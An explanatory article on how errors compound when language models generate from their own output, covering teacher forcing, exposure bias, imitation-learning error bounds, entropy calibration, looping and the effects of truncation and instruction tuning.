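# How errors compound when language models sample their own text, and why this makes their behaviour hard to bound in training

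## What happens when a language model reads its own output?

A language model is a program that uses the text so far to give a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it on text that people wrote. When it generates text, it picks a next piece, adds it to the text, and computes the next probabilities from the longer text. After a page or so, most of the text it is working from is its own output. If it picks a piece that no human writer would have chosen, that piece stays in the text, and everything after it depends on it. This raises doubts about whether long outputs stay correct and whether training can keep a model's behaviour within set limits.

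### Predicting and sampling

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are roughly words. Words in other languages are split more finely. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The text so far is called the prefix, and the probabilities the model gives to all possible next tokens are called the next-token distribution.

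Their running example is the prefix "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network computes a score for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Sampling means choosing a word at random with those probabilities. If the draw gives "all", the model runs again on "So long and thanks for all" and gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

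The probability of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

P(y₁, y₂, …, y_T) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. This factorisation is exact by the rules of probability, so writing from left to right does not in itself cause errors. If a model's probabilities were correct after every prefix, its text would have the same statistics as real text.

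No model is exactly right, so training measures how far off it is, usually with log loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each real next token, averaged over the tokens. If the real text went on "all the", the two terms are −ln 0.44 = 0.82 and −ln 0.77 = 0.26, and the log loss is 0.54 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). A model that gave every real token a probability of 1 would score 0.

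Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It averages the same negative logarithm over the model's own samples instead of over real text (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*). For the four words above, it is 1.21 nats. Four equally likely words would give the maximum, 1.39, and a single certain word would give 0.

Whoever runs the model can change the entropy without retraining by adjusting the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the four words get probabilities of 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy falls to about 0.93 nats. At 0.1, "all" gets 0.95. At 10, all four are close to a quarter. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, which Jurafsky and Martin advise against for large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. When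 the model samples from the unaltered distribution, each odd token is very unlikely, but there are so many that together they turn up often enough to spoil sentences. Slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture illustrate this with "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel," in which no sensible word can follow "accordion".

### Who supplies the prefix

Training on existing text is called teacher forcing. At each position the model receives the real preceding tokens and produces a distribution over the next one, and the training program records the loss on the real next token. The program then adds that real token to the prefix, whatever the model would have picked. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a guessing game that the information theorist Claude Shannon used around 1950. One player guesses a text piece by piece, and after each wrong guess the other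 player supplies the right answer. Free-running generation is the same game without the second player, so the guesser writes down each guess and continues from it.

A toy language can illustrate the difference. It has three tokens, H, T and a slash, and its texts record coin tosses in groups of three: H T T / T H T / and so on. After the first toss, a real text is equally likely to continue with H or T, and never continues with a slash. Suppose a trained model gives H 49%, T 49% and the slash 2% at that point. The table shows the model on a real text that begins H T H, and then on one free run in which it draws H and then a slash, which had a 2% chance.

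| Step | Prefix under teacher forcing | Prefix in the free run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | (empty) |
| 2 | H | H |
| 3 | H T | H / |
| 4 | H T H | H / and whatever the model draws next |

Under teacher forcing, the misplaced 2% barely raises the model's loss. Its log loss at step 2 is −ln 0.49 = 0.713 nats. A perfect model would average ln 2 = 0.693, the entropy of a fair coin, so the excess is 0.020 nats. This excess is the KL divergence from real text to the model, a directed measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the real probability and the model's, averaged over samples of real text. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so two positions like this one give an excess of 0.040 nats.

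If we reverse the KL divergence at step 2, so that it averages over the model's samples instead of real text, it becomes infinite, because the model sometimes produces a slash where real text never has one. Next-token training minimises the version averaged over real text, but generation samples from the model.

The problem starts at step 3 of the free run, where the model must give probabilities after "H /", a prefix absent from its training data. The training loss never included those probabilities, so they depend on how the network generalises from other prefixes. The right continuation is also unclear, because three tosses should follow the slash if it opens a new group, but two if it is a stray mark inside the old one.

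The model may well do something reasonable, such as writing three tosses and carrying on, with one short group as the only flaw. Or it may give a second slash a probability of 40%, sample it, and reach an even stranger prefix. Either behaviour is compatible with the same log loss on real text. Cao and colleagues assume the pessimistic case in a simplified model, where a single token seen only once in training makes the output high-entropy at every later step. They make this assumption to build intuition, so it isn't evidence that real models behave so badly.

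Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the chance of the first slip, the early slash, from 2% to about 0.08%, and always taking the most likely token eliminates it. But neither setting corrects the model's scores after "H /", and the prefix still consists of the model's own output.

There is some direct evidence that networks enter unfamiliar internal states when they run freely. In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry an internal state forward. They plotted the internal states of a vocal synthesis network under free running and teacher forcing, and by step 500 the two sets of states occupied separate regions of the plot. They used t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and distorts distances, so the plot is better evidence that the states separate than of how far apart they are. The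 network was also far smaller than a current language model.

### Where the name came from

*Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pearlmutter, 1988), a technical report dated 31 December 1988, lists teacher forcing among its elaborations of the basic method. Later papers usually credit teacher forcing to *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989), which derived a way for recurrent networks to learn while they run.

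Robotics researchers encountered the same mismatch in imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's demonstrations. A program that learns to steer from a good driver sees the middle of the road nearly all the time. After its first bad turn, it sees the edge of the road, which the demonstrations rarely show. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) explain that the learner's predictions affect its later inputs, which breaks the usual statistical assumption that training and test cases come independently from one distribution. They also restate a worst-case bound, from Ross and Bagnell's (2010) *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, on how fast the mistakes multiply.

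In text generation, the prefix is the situation, the next token is the action, and the people who wrote the training text are the expert. The model is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) count text generation as imitation learning in this sense in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, but they also argue that the classic analysis is too pessimistic about some learners that train with log loss.

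*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described how, in networks that caption images and parse sentences, early mistakes are fed back as input and can put the model in a part of its state space that it never reached in training. A few months later, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named this problem exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real data and never to its own predictions. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) still explains the term with a remark by Wiseman and Rush (2016) that the model is not exposed to its own errors during training. The book attributes exposure bias to the way people train these models and not to the form of the models, which is consistent with the factorisation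 being exact.

Strictly defined, exposure bias is a mismatch between the prefixes a model sees in training and the prefixes it generates. Any model trained only by teacher forcing has this mismatch when it generates text, unless its probabilities are perfect. How much harm the mismatch causes is an empirical question, but the early papers tended not to separate the harm from the mismatch itself. Ranzato and colleagues state in their introduction that errors "will quickly accumulate", which doesn't follow from the definition alone.

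Most of those papers concern small recurrent networks. Large language models have a different internal design, but they still learn by teacher forcing in pretraining, the long first stage on text from the web, and in the next stage, when developers train them on instructions paired with suitable responses. Current models then go through further stages, some of which do train them on their own output.

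### Wrong answers and broken limits

Developers want some outputs never to appear. For example, Jurafsky and Martin reproduce part of the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, including the rule that Claude does not provide information that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's input. As a working definition, a model stays within bounds if the chance of its producing a forbidden output stays below a stated level.

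The line about weapons is more text in the model's prefix. It changes the next-token distribution, perhaps very strongly, and the model then samples from that distribution as usual. Developers also train models to respect such limits, which changes the weights, but the last step is still sampling from a distribution.

Breaking a limit is different from making a mistake, and Jurafsky and Martin's figure on the stages of training contains an example of each. One training question asks how many slices there are in two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8. The answer is 48, so a model that answers 46 is wrong but has broken no limit. Another question asks how to embezzle money, and the developers prefer a refusal to a reply that begins with forging expense reports. That reply would break a limit even if every detail in it were accurate.

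Limits on a model's behaviour also call for more reliability than its capabilities do. A model that gets one sum in a hundred wrong is still useful for many purposes, but a model that gives usable weapons advice once in a hundred requests is unacceptable, and once in ten thousand is probably unacceptable too. Limits therefore depend on rare outputs, and an average such as log loss is least informative about those.

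Both failures can occur in the coin-toss language. Suppose the developer's limit is that two slashes never appear in a row. The early slash after "H" is then an error but not a breach. If the model gives a 2% chance to that slash and a 40% chance to another slash after "H /", the chance of a breach at the next step is 0.02 × 0.40, or 8 in every 1,000 texts that begin with H. The developer can estimate the 2% from the model's probabilities on real text, but not the 40%, because real text never contains the prefix "H /".

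## How does a small error per token become a large error per text?

The coin-toss model put 2% of its probability on a misplaced slash, an error of 0.020 nats at one position. A language model makes errors at nearly every position, most of them much smaller, and a long answer has thousands of positions. The errors are simple to add up, but their effect on a text is harder to determine because it depends on what the model does after a slip.

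### Adding up the errors

Let P be the distribution of real texts and Q the distribution of the model's texts. Each gives a text a probability that is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per token:

ln [P(y₁, …, y_T) / Q(y₁, …, y_T)] = Σₜ ln [P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Now average both sides over real texts. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions of whole texts. On the right, averaging over the next token while holding the prefix fixed turns each term into the KL divergence between two next-token distributions. Averaging over prefixes as well gives the chain rule:

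KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E_P [ KL( P(· | prefix) ‖ Q(· | prefix) ) ]

E_P is an average over prefixes from real text. The equation is exact and doesn't assume that errors at different positions are independent. The log loss measured in training, times the number of tokens, equals this sum plus the entropy of real text, which training can't change.

Swapping P and Q gives KL(Q ‖ P), which is also an exact sum, but with every prefix sampled from the model. A developer can't compute it because that requires the real next-token probabilities after prefixes that nobody wrote.

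Suppose a model's excess loss is only 0.001 nats per token, a twentieth of the excess loss from the slash. Over 2,000 tokens, that adds up to 2 nats. This total gives an upper bound on the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of texts. One minus this distance is the overlap, the share of probability the two distributions have in common. The distance is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality and at most √(1 − e^(−KL)) by the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. The table uses whichever bound is tighter.

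| Tokens | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation at most | Overlap at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.99998 | 0.002% |

At 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 1, which the total variation distance can never exceed anyway. The other inequality guarantees an overlap of only 7%, though the true overlap may be much larger.

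A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean that the texts are bad. Suppose two models each have an excess log loss of 0.001 nats per token. The first has a 0.1% chance at every step of writing a token that real text never has there, so about 86% of its 2,000-token texts contain at least one such token. The second imitates records of fair coin tosses but gives heads a 52.2% chance. Its 2,000-toss texts average 1,045 heads instead of 1,000, which a reader who counted could often detect, but no single text has anything wrong with it.

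### A slip with no way back

The chain rule can be used to count errors, but not to measure how much harm they do. Ross and Bagnell bounded that harm for imitation learning. Suppose a learner departs from the expert with an average probability of ε per step in situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each of T steps is at most 1. Then the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

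*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal argument for how errors compound. Suppose a learner generates T steps and has probability ε of making its first error at any step it reaches without one. The first error then comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the learner errs at every step from then on, it makes T − t + 1 errors. Weighting these counts by their probabilities and summing over t gives an expected total of at most T errors, and at most about T²ε.

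An error in a running total is a slip of this kind. Suppose a model adds up a column of 1,000 figures, writing the new total after each one. When the previous total is right, it gets the next one wrong one time in 10,000. Under teacher forcing, it makes 0.1 mistakes per column on average. When it runs freely, one wrong total makes every later total wrong, and the average rises to about 48 mistakes per column. About nine columns in ten have no mistakes, and the rest average roughly 500. Doubling the column to 2,000 figures raises the overall average to about 187, nearly four times as many.

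So quadratic growth does occur, and the bound is tight apart from a constant factor. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

The same formula applies to a text that should alternate H T H T. If the model continues from its own last letter, one slip makes every following letter wrong until a second slip corrects the sequence. With the numbers from the running total, the formula gives 47 mistakes.

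In the running-total example, the model's additions are as accurate after the slip as before, but even a perfect adder who took over at that point would carry the wrong total forward. Ross and colleagues' linear bound accounts for this lasting effect through u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner errs at rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

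If the adder never rechecks the column, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again. If the expert re-adds the column from the top every ten lines, a slip spoils at most ten totals. The bound is then 10 × 1,000 × 0.0001, or one wrong total per column. But the learner has to learn to re-add too, and ε now includes the errors it makes after its own slips, which teacher forcing doesn't measure. Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm addresses this by having the expert label the situations the learner reaches.

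*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) relates accumulated error to the structure of the task. The error has an upper bound when tokens depend mainly on their neighbours and a lower bound when they depend on many distant tokens. A perfect verifier that intervenes occasionally reduces the error. Majumdar counts code among the tasks with short-range dependencies, which is debatable because a program may call a function thousands of tokens after defining it.

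Something like unrecovered slips also appears in measurements. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) replaced some layers of a language model with approximations, which slightly changed its scores at every token. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by 3% on school mathematics problems with answers of about 1,500 tokens, and by 41% on competition problems with answers of about 16,000. A constant chance of an unrecovered slip, between 2 and 4 in 100,000 per token, roughly accounts for both figures. The competition problems are also harder, though, so length may not explain the whole gap. Further training removed much of the length-dependent drop in accuracy.

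### When length does not matter

The imitation bounds take ε as given. A learner that trains on longer texts also sees more evidence, however, and may end up with a smaller ε. Foster and colleagues show that with log loss this can cancel the effect of length entirely. Their result rests on these assumptions:

- The training data are n complete texts, independent samples from the true distribution.
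- The class of candidate models contains the true distribution exactly, a condition called realizability.
- Training finds the candidate with the lowest log loss on the data.
- The logarithm of the number of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the texts. This is plausible when a model uses the same weights at every position, as current language models do. (Infinite classes need a different measure of size.)
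- The total score for a text lies between 0 and some fixed R, however long the text is.

The first three are enough to bound the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over all texts of (√P − √Q)², which runs from 0 to 2. With probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(P, Q) ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

where N is the number of candidates. The length T doesn't appear. If ln(N/δ) is 1,000 and there are a million training texts, the squared distance is at most 0.002. On any quality scale from 0 to 1, the model's average score is then within √0.002, or about 0.045, of the average for real text. That holds whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000.

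This is consistent with 0.001 nats growing to 2 nats, because that calculation held the error per token fixed. A candidate with an error of 0.001 nats per token is off by 2 nats per text at 2,000 tokens and by 20 at 20,000, so longer training texts rule it out sooner. The candidate that remains has a smaller error per token, roughly proportional to 1/T, so its total error per text stays about the same.

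The proof also deals with the mismatch between real and self-written prefixes, at least for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. The chance that the learner ever departs from such an expert is the same whether we follow the expert's text or the learner's, because the two texts are identical up to the first departure. Testing the learner on its own prefixes therefore adds no extra loss, and its expected loss is at most 8R ln(2N/δ)/n.

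Human writers vary, since several continuations are usually acceptable. For a varying expert, the guaranteed loss generally shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. If each token can add a loss of up to 1, so that R grows with T, the number of training texts needed can still grow with T² in the worst case.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and longer runs did not make the imitator noticeably worse. In their language task, which was to close a string of brackets in the right order, losses rose with length. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer strings, so the class of candidates has to grow too. This means the fourth assumption fails. The bracket language is very simple, but this exception came in the test closest to ordinary text generation.

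### When no candidate is exact

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop realizability. If no candidate matches the true distribution, the best one is still some distance away, and training may not choose the best one. They ask for the smallest factor C such that

D²(chosen model) ≤ C × D²(best candidate) + a term that vanishes as data grow

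For next-token prediction with log loss, they prove that C can grow in proportion to the length T. In some cases, the best candidate has a squared distance of at most ε², but training picks one whose squared distance is on the order of ε²T, up to a constant ceiling.

A made-up example shows how log loss can choose so badly. Each prompt has exactly one right answer, 2,000 tokens long, and there are two candidates:

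- Candidate A is perfect on 9,999 prompts in 10,000. On the remaining one it gives each right token a probability of only 1%.
- Candidate B gives each right token 99.96% on every prompt.

A fails on only one prompt in 10,000, but each failure adds so much log loss that A averages 0.92 nats per answer, against 0.80 for B. Training therefore selects B, even though B makes a mistake somewhere in 55% of its answers. With answers of 100 tokens, training would still select B, but B would fail only 4% of the time. A's failure rate is the same at both lengths, so wrongly selecting B adds more failures when answers are longer. If the model class also contained an exact model, its loss would be zero and training would select it at any length.

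This is also why the two theorems agree. The factor C multiplies the best candidate's error, so if that error is zero, as Foster and colleagues assume, the product is zero however large C is.

Rohatgi and colleagues then look for methods with a smaller factor. In the table, W is the limit on how far a real next-token probability can exceed a candidate's, and δ is the allowed chance of failure.

| Method | Factor C, up to constants |
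|---|---|
| Log loss, no limit on W | can be infinite |
| Log loss, limited W | T ln W / δ |
| Log loss on separate parts of the data, then a comparison of the results | T ln W |
| Any loss that adds up over tokens | at least T in the worst case |
| The ρ-estimator, which compares candidates on whole texts | 1 |

The ρ-estimator shows that the data contain enough information to avoid the amplification. But the estimator has to find the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for large classes of candidates.

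Efficient algorithms are unlikely to do much better. Rohatgi and colleagues study a simplified class of models with fixed features and a softmax output. Assuming that learning parities with noise is hard, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, they show that no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce C to e^((ln T)^(1−c)) for any fixed c above zero, at least when there are as many features as tokens. That factor grows more slowly than any power of T, so the result doesn't rule out a factor such as √T. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they also give an algorithm that reduces C to T/K for any constant K by learning the text in chunks of K tokens, but the computation it needs rises very steeply with K.

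Real language models are almost certainly in the inexact case. Rohatgi and colleagues give two reasons: any model's capacity is limited compared with the variety of text on the internet, and small models often learn from larger ones. This doesn't imply that real models suffer amplification by a factor of T. The proof for token-level losses uses an artificial class with no shared weights, whose best candidate has an error of only 2^(−T), and Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that their measure of misfit is the right one for pretraining. Foster and colleagues show that the effect of length disappears if the misfit is small in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure that heavily penalises a model for nearly ruling out real texts. Candidate A would fail that test badly. The theory is therefore consistent with anything from no amplification to a great deal, so the amount in a given model has to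 be measured.

### Separating drift from ordinary error

A model that is bad at predicting real text will also be bad at generating it, so a high error in generation doesn't prove drift. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, proposed a metric that separates the two. It needs two sums over the first ℓ tokens. Both add up the KL divergence from the reference distribution to the model's next-token distribution, but they use different prefixes:

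- R(ℓ) uses prefixes that the model generated.
- B(ℓ) uses prefixes from real text, so it is the ordinary prediction error.

Excess accumulated error is the difference as a percentage of the ordinary error:

100% × (R(ℓ) − B(ℓ)) / B(ℓ)

If a model accumulates 2 nats of error on real prefixes and 3 on its own, the excess is 50%. An excess of zero means no measurable drift. The excess can also be negative if the model writes prefixes that are easy to continue, although Arora and colleagues treat B(ℓ) as a minimum.

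They applied the metric to the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which continued Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. The excess was 61% when the model always took the most likely token, 39% when it sampled at a temperature of 1, and 25% at 1.2. Log loss on real text was a poor measure of the drift. Its correlation with the error per token was 0.9997 on real prefixes but only 0.40 in generation.

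Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the error as nearly quadratic. The curve does bend upwards, but the total is only 1.25 to 1.6 times the ordinary error, while the worst case at 512 tokens would be hundreds of times. That worst case is only a rough guide, because it assumes a loss of at most 1 per step and KL divergence has no maximum. A low excess also doesn't show that the text is accurate. At a temperature of 1.2, the model wrote fluently about General Grant's arrest at an invented "Battle of Camp Amish".

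The metric's weakness is its reference. Nobody knows the real next-token probabilities after a strange prefix, so Arora and colleagues used another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Recent work mostly applies the metric to distillation, where a small student model learns from a larger teacher, and the teacher serves as the reference. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) defines the metric this way, and *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) does the same for long chains of reasoning. This makes the metric practical, because the teacher's probabilities can be computed after any prefix, but it then measures drift from the teacher rather than from the real probabilities.

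The excess percentage can also mislead. A student that accumulates 1 nat of error on the teacher's prefixes and 2 nats on its own has an excess of 100%. Another with 4 and 6 nats has an excess of 50%, though it is three times as far from the teacher when it generates. It makes sense to report both sums alongside the percentage.

The teacher may also be less reliable on text the student has written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) paired a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with two much larger teachers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b. The student became less confident when it had to follow the teacher's reasoning, as exposure bias would predict. But the teachers also gave consistently low probabilities to the student's tokens, and their next-token distributions differed more between student-written and teacher-written prefixes as the text grew longer. Some of the measured student drift may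 therefore come from the teacher's unfamiliarity with the student's writing.

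## What does entropy tell us about generated text going wrong?

Arora and colleagues needed a second model to measure drift. Entropy is a cruder check that requires only the model itself and some human text.

### Matching entropy to log loss

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared a model's entropy over its own texts with its log loss on human texts. The model has calibrated entropy if the two are equal:

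E_Q[−ln Q(y)] = E_P[−ln Q(y)]

As before, P is the distribution of real texts and Q is the model's. Entropy is the loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct, so the model is calibrated when its entropy matches its actual loss.

The comparison is most useful when made separately at each position. At the first generated token, the entropy and the log loss use the same real prefix, and training pushes them together, because if they differed, a slightly higher or lower temperature could reduce the log loss. At later positions, the log loss still uses real prefixes, while the entropy uses prefixes the model wrote. A gap that widens with position is therefore a sign of drift, in which the model's predictions after its own text are more or less spread out than its predictions on real text.

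If the model's excess loss is ε nats per token, then by the chain rule its excess loss over the first t tokens is about εt nats. By Pinsker's inequality, up to roughly √(εt) of the model's prefixes could then be unlike real ones, and the entropy on those prefixes could be anything. Cao and colleagues summarise the resulting limit on the entropy gap at step t as ε + √(εt). For ε = 0.001, that is about 0.3 nats at step 100 and 1 nat at step 1,000.

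The original bound is looser, because it includes the vocabulary size M. It limits the average gap over a text of T tokens to

√(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the same ε, the bound allows 4.9 nats over 100 tokens and 15 nats over 1,000. Entropy cannot exceed ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, so the bound places no restriction on it at 1,000 tokens. Braverman and colleagues add that no better bound holds in the worst case.

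The measured models did drift, though by much less than that. GPT-2's log loss on real web text was equivalent to choosing among 23.7 equally likely options at each step. In long texts it generated, its entropy was equivalent to 61.2 options, a gap of 0.95 nats per token.

A small gap between a model's entropy and its log loss doesn't prove that its text is right. The coin-toss imitator that gives heads a 52.2% chance has an entropy of 0.692 nats per toss and a log loss of 0.694 on fair tosses, so it is almost perfectly calibrated at any length despite its bias.

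### Longer texts and larger models

Cao and colleagues made the comparison for 19 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models had between 410 million and 72 billion parameters and continued Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum and solutions to programming contests. Each continuation began from 128 tokens of human text and ran to at most 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples per model and dataset.

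On human text, the log loss stayed flat or fell slightly with position. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that in many English sources it keeps falling up to at least 10,000 characters of context, so human writing gives us no reason to expect rising entropy. Yet the entropy of the models' own text rose steadily. It rose about as fast in large models as in small ones on the articles and stories, but more slowly in the larger models on code.

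Cao and colleagues fitted the calibration error (average entropy minus average log loss) to a power of the parameter count. For code the exponent was around −0.3, so ten times as many parameters halve the error. For prose it was around −0.05, so the same increase removes only 11% of the error.

Their rare-token model offers an explanation, in which a single token that appeared only once in training derails everything after it. Let q be the chance of drawing such a token at any step, and C the extra entropy per step after a derailment. While qt is small, the expected entropy at step t is the normal entropy plus qtC, so it rises linearly. Over L tokens, the excess adds up to qCL(L − 1)/2, the same quadratic growth as in the running total that nobody rechecks.

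More training data makes q smaller, but how quickly depends on how heavy the tail of rare tokens is. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, with the i-th most common word's frequency proportional to 1/i^α. With m training tokens, q is then proportional to m^(1/α − 1). At α = 1.5, ten times the data cuts q by slightly more than half. When α is close to 1, q hardly changes, because new rare words appear almost as fast as the old ones become familiar. If developers scale parameters and data together, the same exponent should apply to model size.

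| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Measured, Pythia and Llama 2 | Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Contest code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The predictions are roughly right, but they are weak support for the theory because there are only three datasets, and the two prose sets have similar values of α. Cao and colleagues also measured α on the test datasets instead of the training data, most of which is unpublished. The formula assumes that α is above 1, so the positive exponent for Wikipedia is best read as "no improvement". Also, one unusual word doesn't normally make a large model's text incoherent. Cao and colleagues suggest that rare concepts have this effect in practice, which is plausible, but concepts are harder to count than words.

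The newer families improve faster with size than the older ones on all three datasets. Cao and colleagues guess that this is because developers now finish pretraining on cleaner, less varied text. All 19 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may have continued since.

### Gibberish and loops

Generated text can go wrong at both high and low entropy. When Cao and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-14B's Wikipedia continuations by entropy, the highest-entropy text was incoherent. One excerpt, at 4.9 nats per token, moves from inflection marks to alchemy to clay within a few lines. Another, at 7.6 nats, consists of random letters and scraps of web markup. The lowest-entropy text was repetitive or copied from the training data. One excerpt lists tropical storms in alphabetical order, and another, at 0.07 nats, summarises an episode of *The Office*.

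Text with normal entropy can still contain factual errors. Cao and colleagues rate text in the middle of the entropy range, around 2.5 nats, as high quality. It does read fluently, but one of their three excerpts gives a game show's debut as August 13 and then places an event on "the following evening", August 19.

Loops are still a problem for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 units of text at least 20 times. When the models always took the most likely token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that served as its teacher, looped in 4%. A student that had learned the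 teacher's distribution perfectly would have looped at the same rate.

Pipis and colleagues propose the following mechanism. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher gives 70% to the correct next step and 30% to restating a known fact. The student can't distinguish the correct step from four others, so it minimizes log loss by giving each of the five 14%. Restating the fact keeps its 30% and is now the most likely option. A student that always takes the most likely option restates the fact, returns to the same point, and restates it again. The probability of repeating a passage also grows each time the passage appears.

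A higher temperature breaks the loop, but it doesn't teach the student the correct step, which still has only a 14% chance. In the experiments, the students' responses were still longer than the teacher's even at temperatures where looping had largely disappeared. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. The same gap in what a model has learned can cause loops at a low temperature and wandering at a high one.

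### What truncation costs

People rarely sample from a model's full distribution. Besides lowering the temperature, they truncate the distribution by removing unlikely tokens at each step and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few of them. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.

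The table applies some of these to the example "So long and thanks for", with four candidate next words. The last column is the loss if the real next word is "that", the least likely of the four.

| Setting | all | the | your | that | Entropy (nats) | Loss on "that" (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 | 2.5 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 3.9 |
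| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 | 1.01 | infinite |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | infinite |

Every setting lowers the entropy and makes the model worse at covering what people write, so Cao and colleagues use log loss on human text to measure diversity. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.8 in small steps, entropy fell and log loss rose at each step. The temperature that balanced entropy and log loss was about the same for small and large models. This may explain why people still truncate large models about as much as small ones, although the large models write better.

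Truncation can prevent slips from being sampled. In the coin-toss language, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excludes the misplaced slash after "H". But like lowering the temperature, it doesn't correct the model's scores after "H /", which still matter if a user types that prefix.

### Instruction tuning makes a similar trade

Chat models write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift. Part of the reason is that instruction tuning lowers entropy and raises log loss on human text, as Cao and colleagues found for Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. In the largest models, tuning went too far and left entropy below log loss. Llama 3 was an exception, since tuning seemed to increase its calibration error. Cao and colleagues suspect this happened because the software split its text into tokens incorrectly.

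Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the size of the effect. They express entropy as a branching factor, which is *e* raised to the average entropy per token and can be read as the number of equally likely choices at each step. Tuning after pretraining cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. (Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can lower entropy further.)

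Truncation matters less after tuning, because tuning has already removed most of the alternatives. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions, first at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.9 and then at temperature 1 without truncation. Accuracy fell from 78% to 63.5% for the base Llama-3-70B, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for its instruction-tuned version. Smaller models depended more on truncation. Even the tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 63% to 50.5%.

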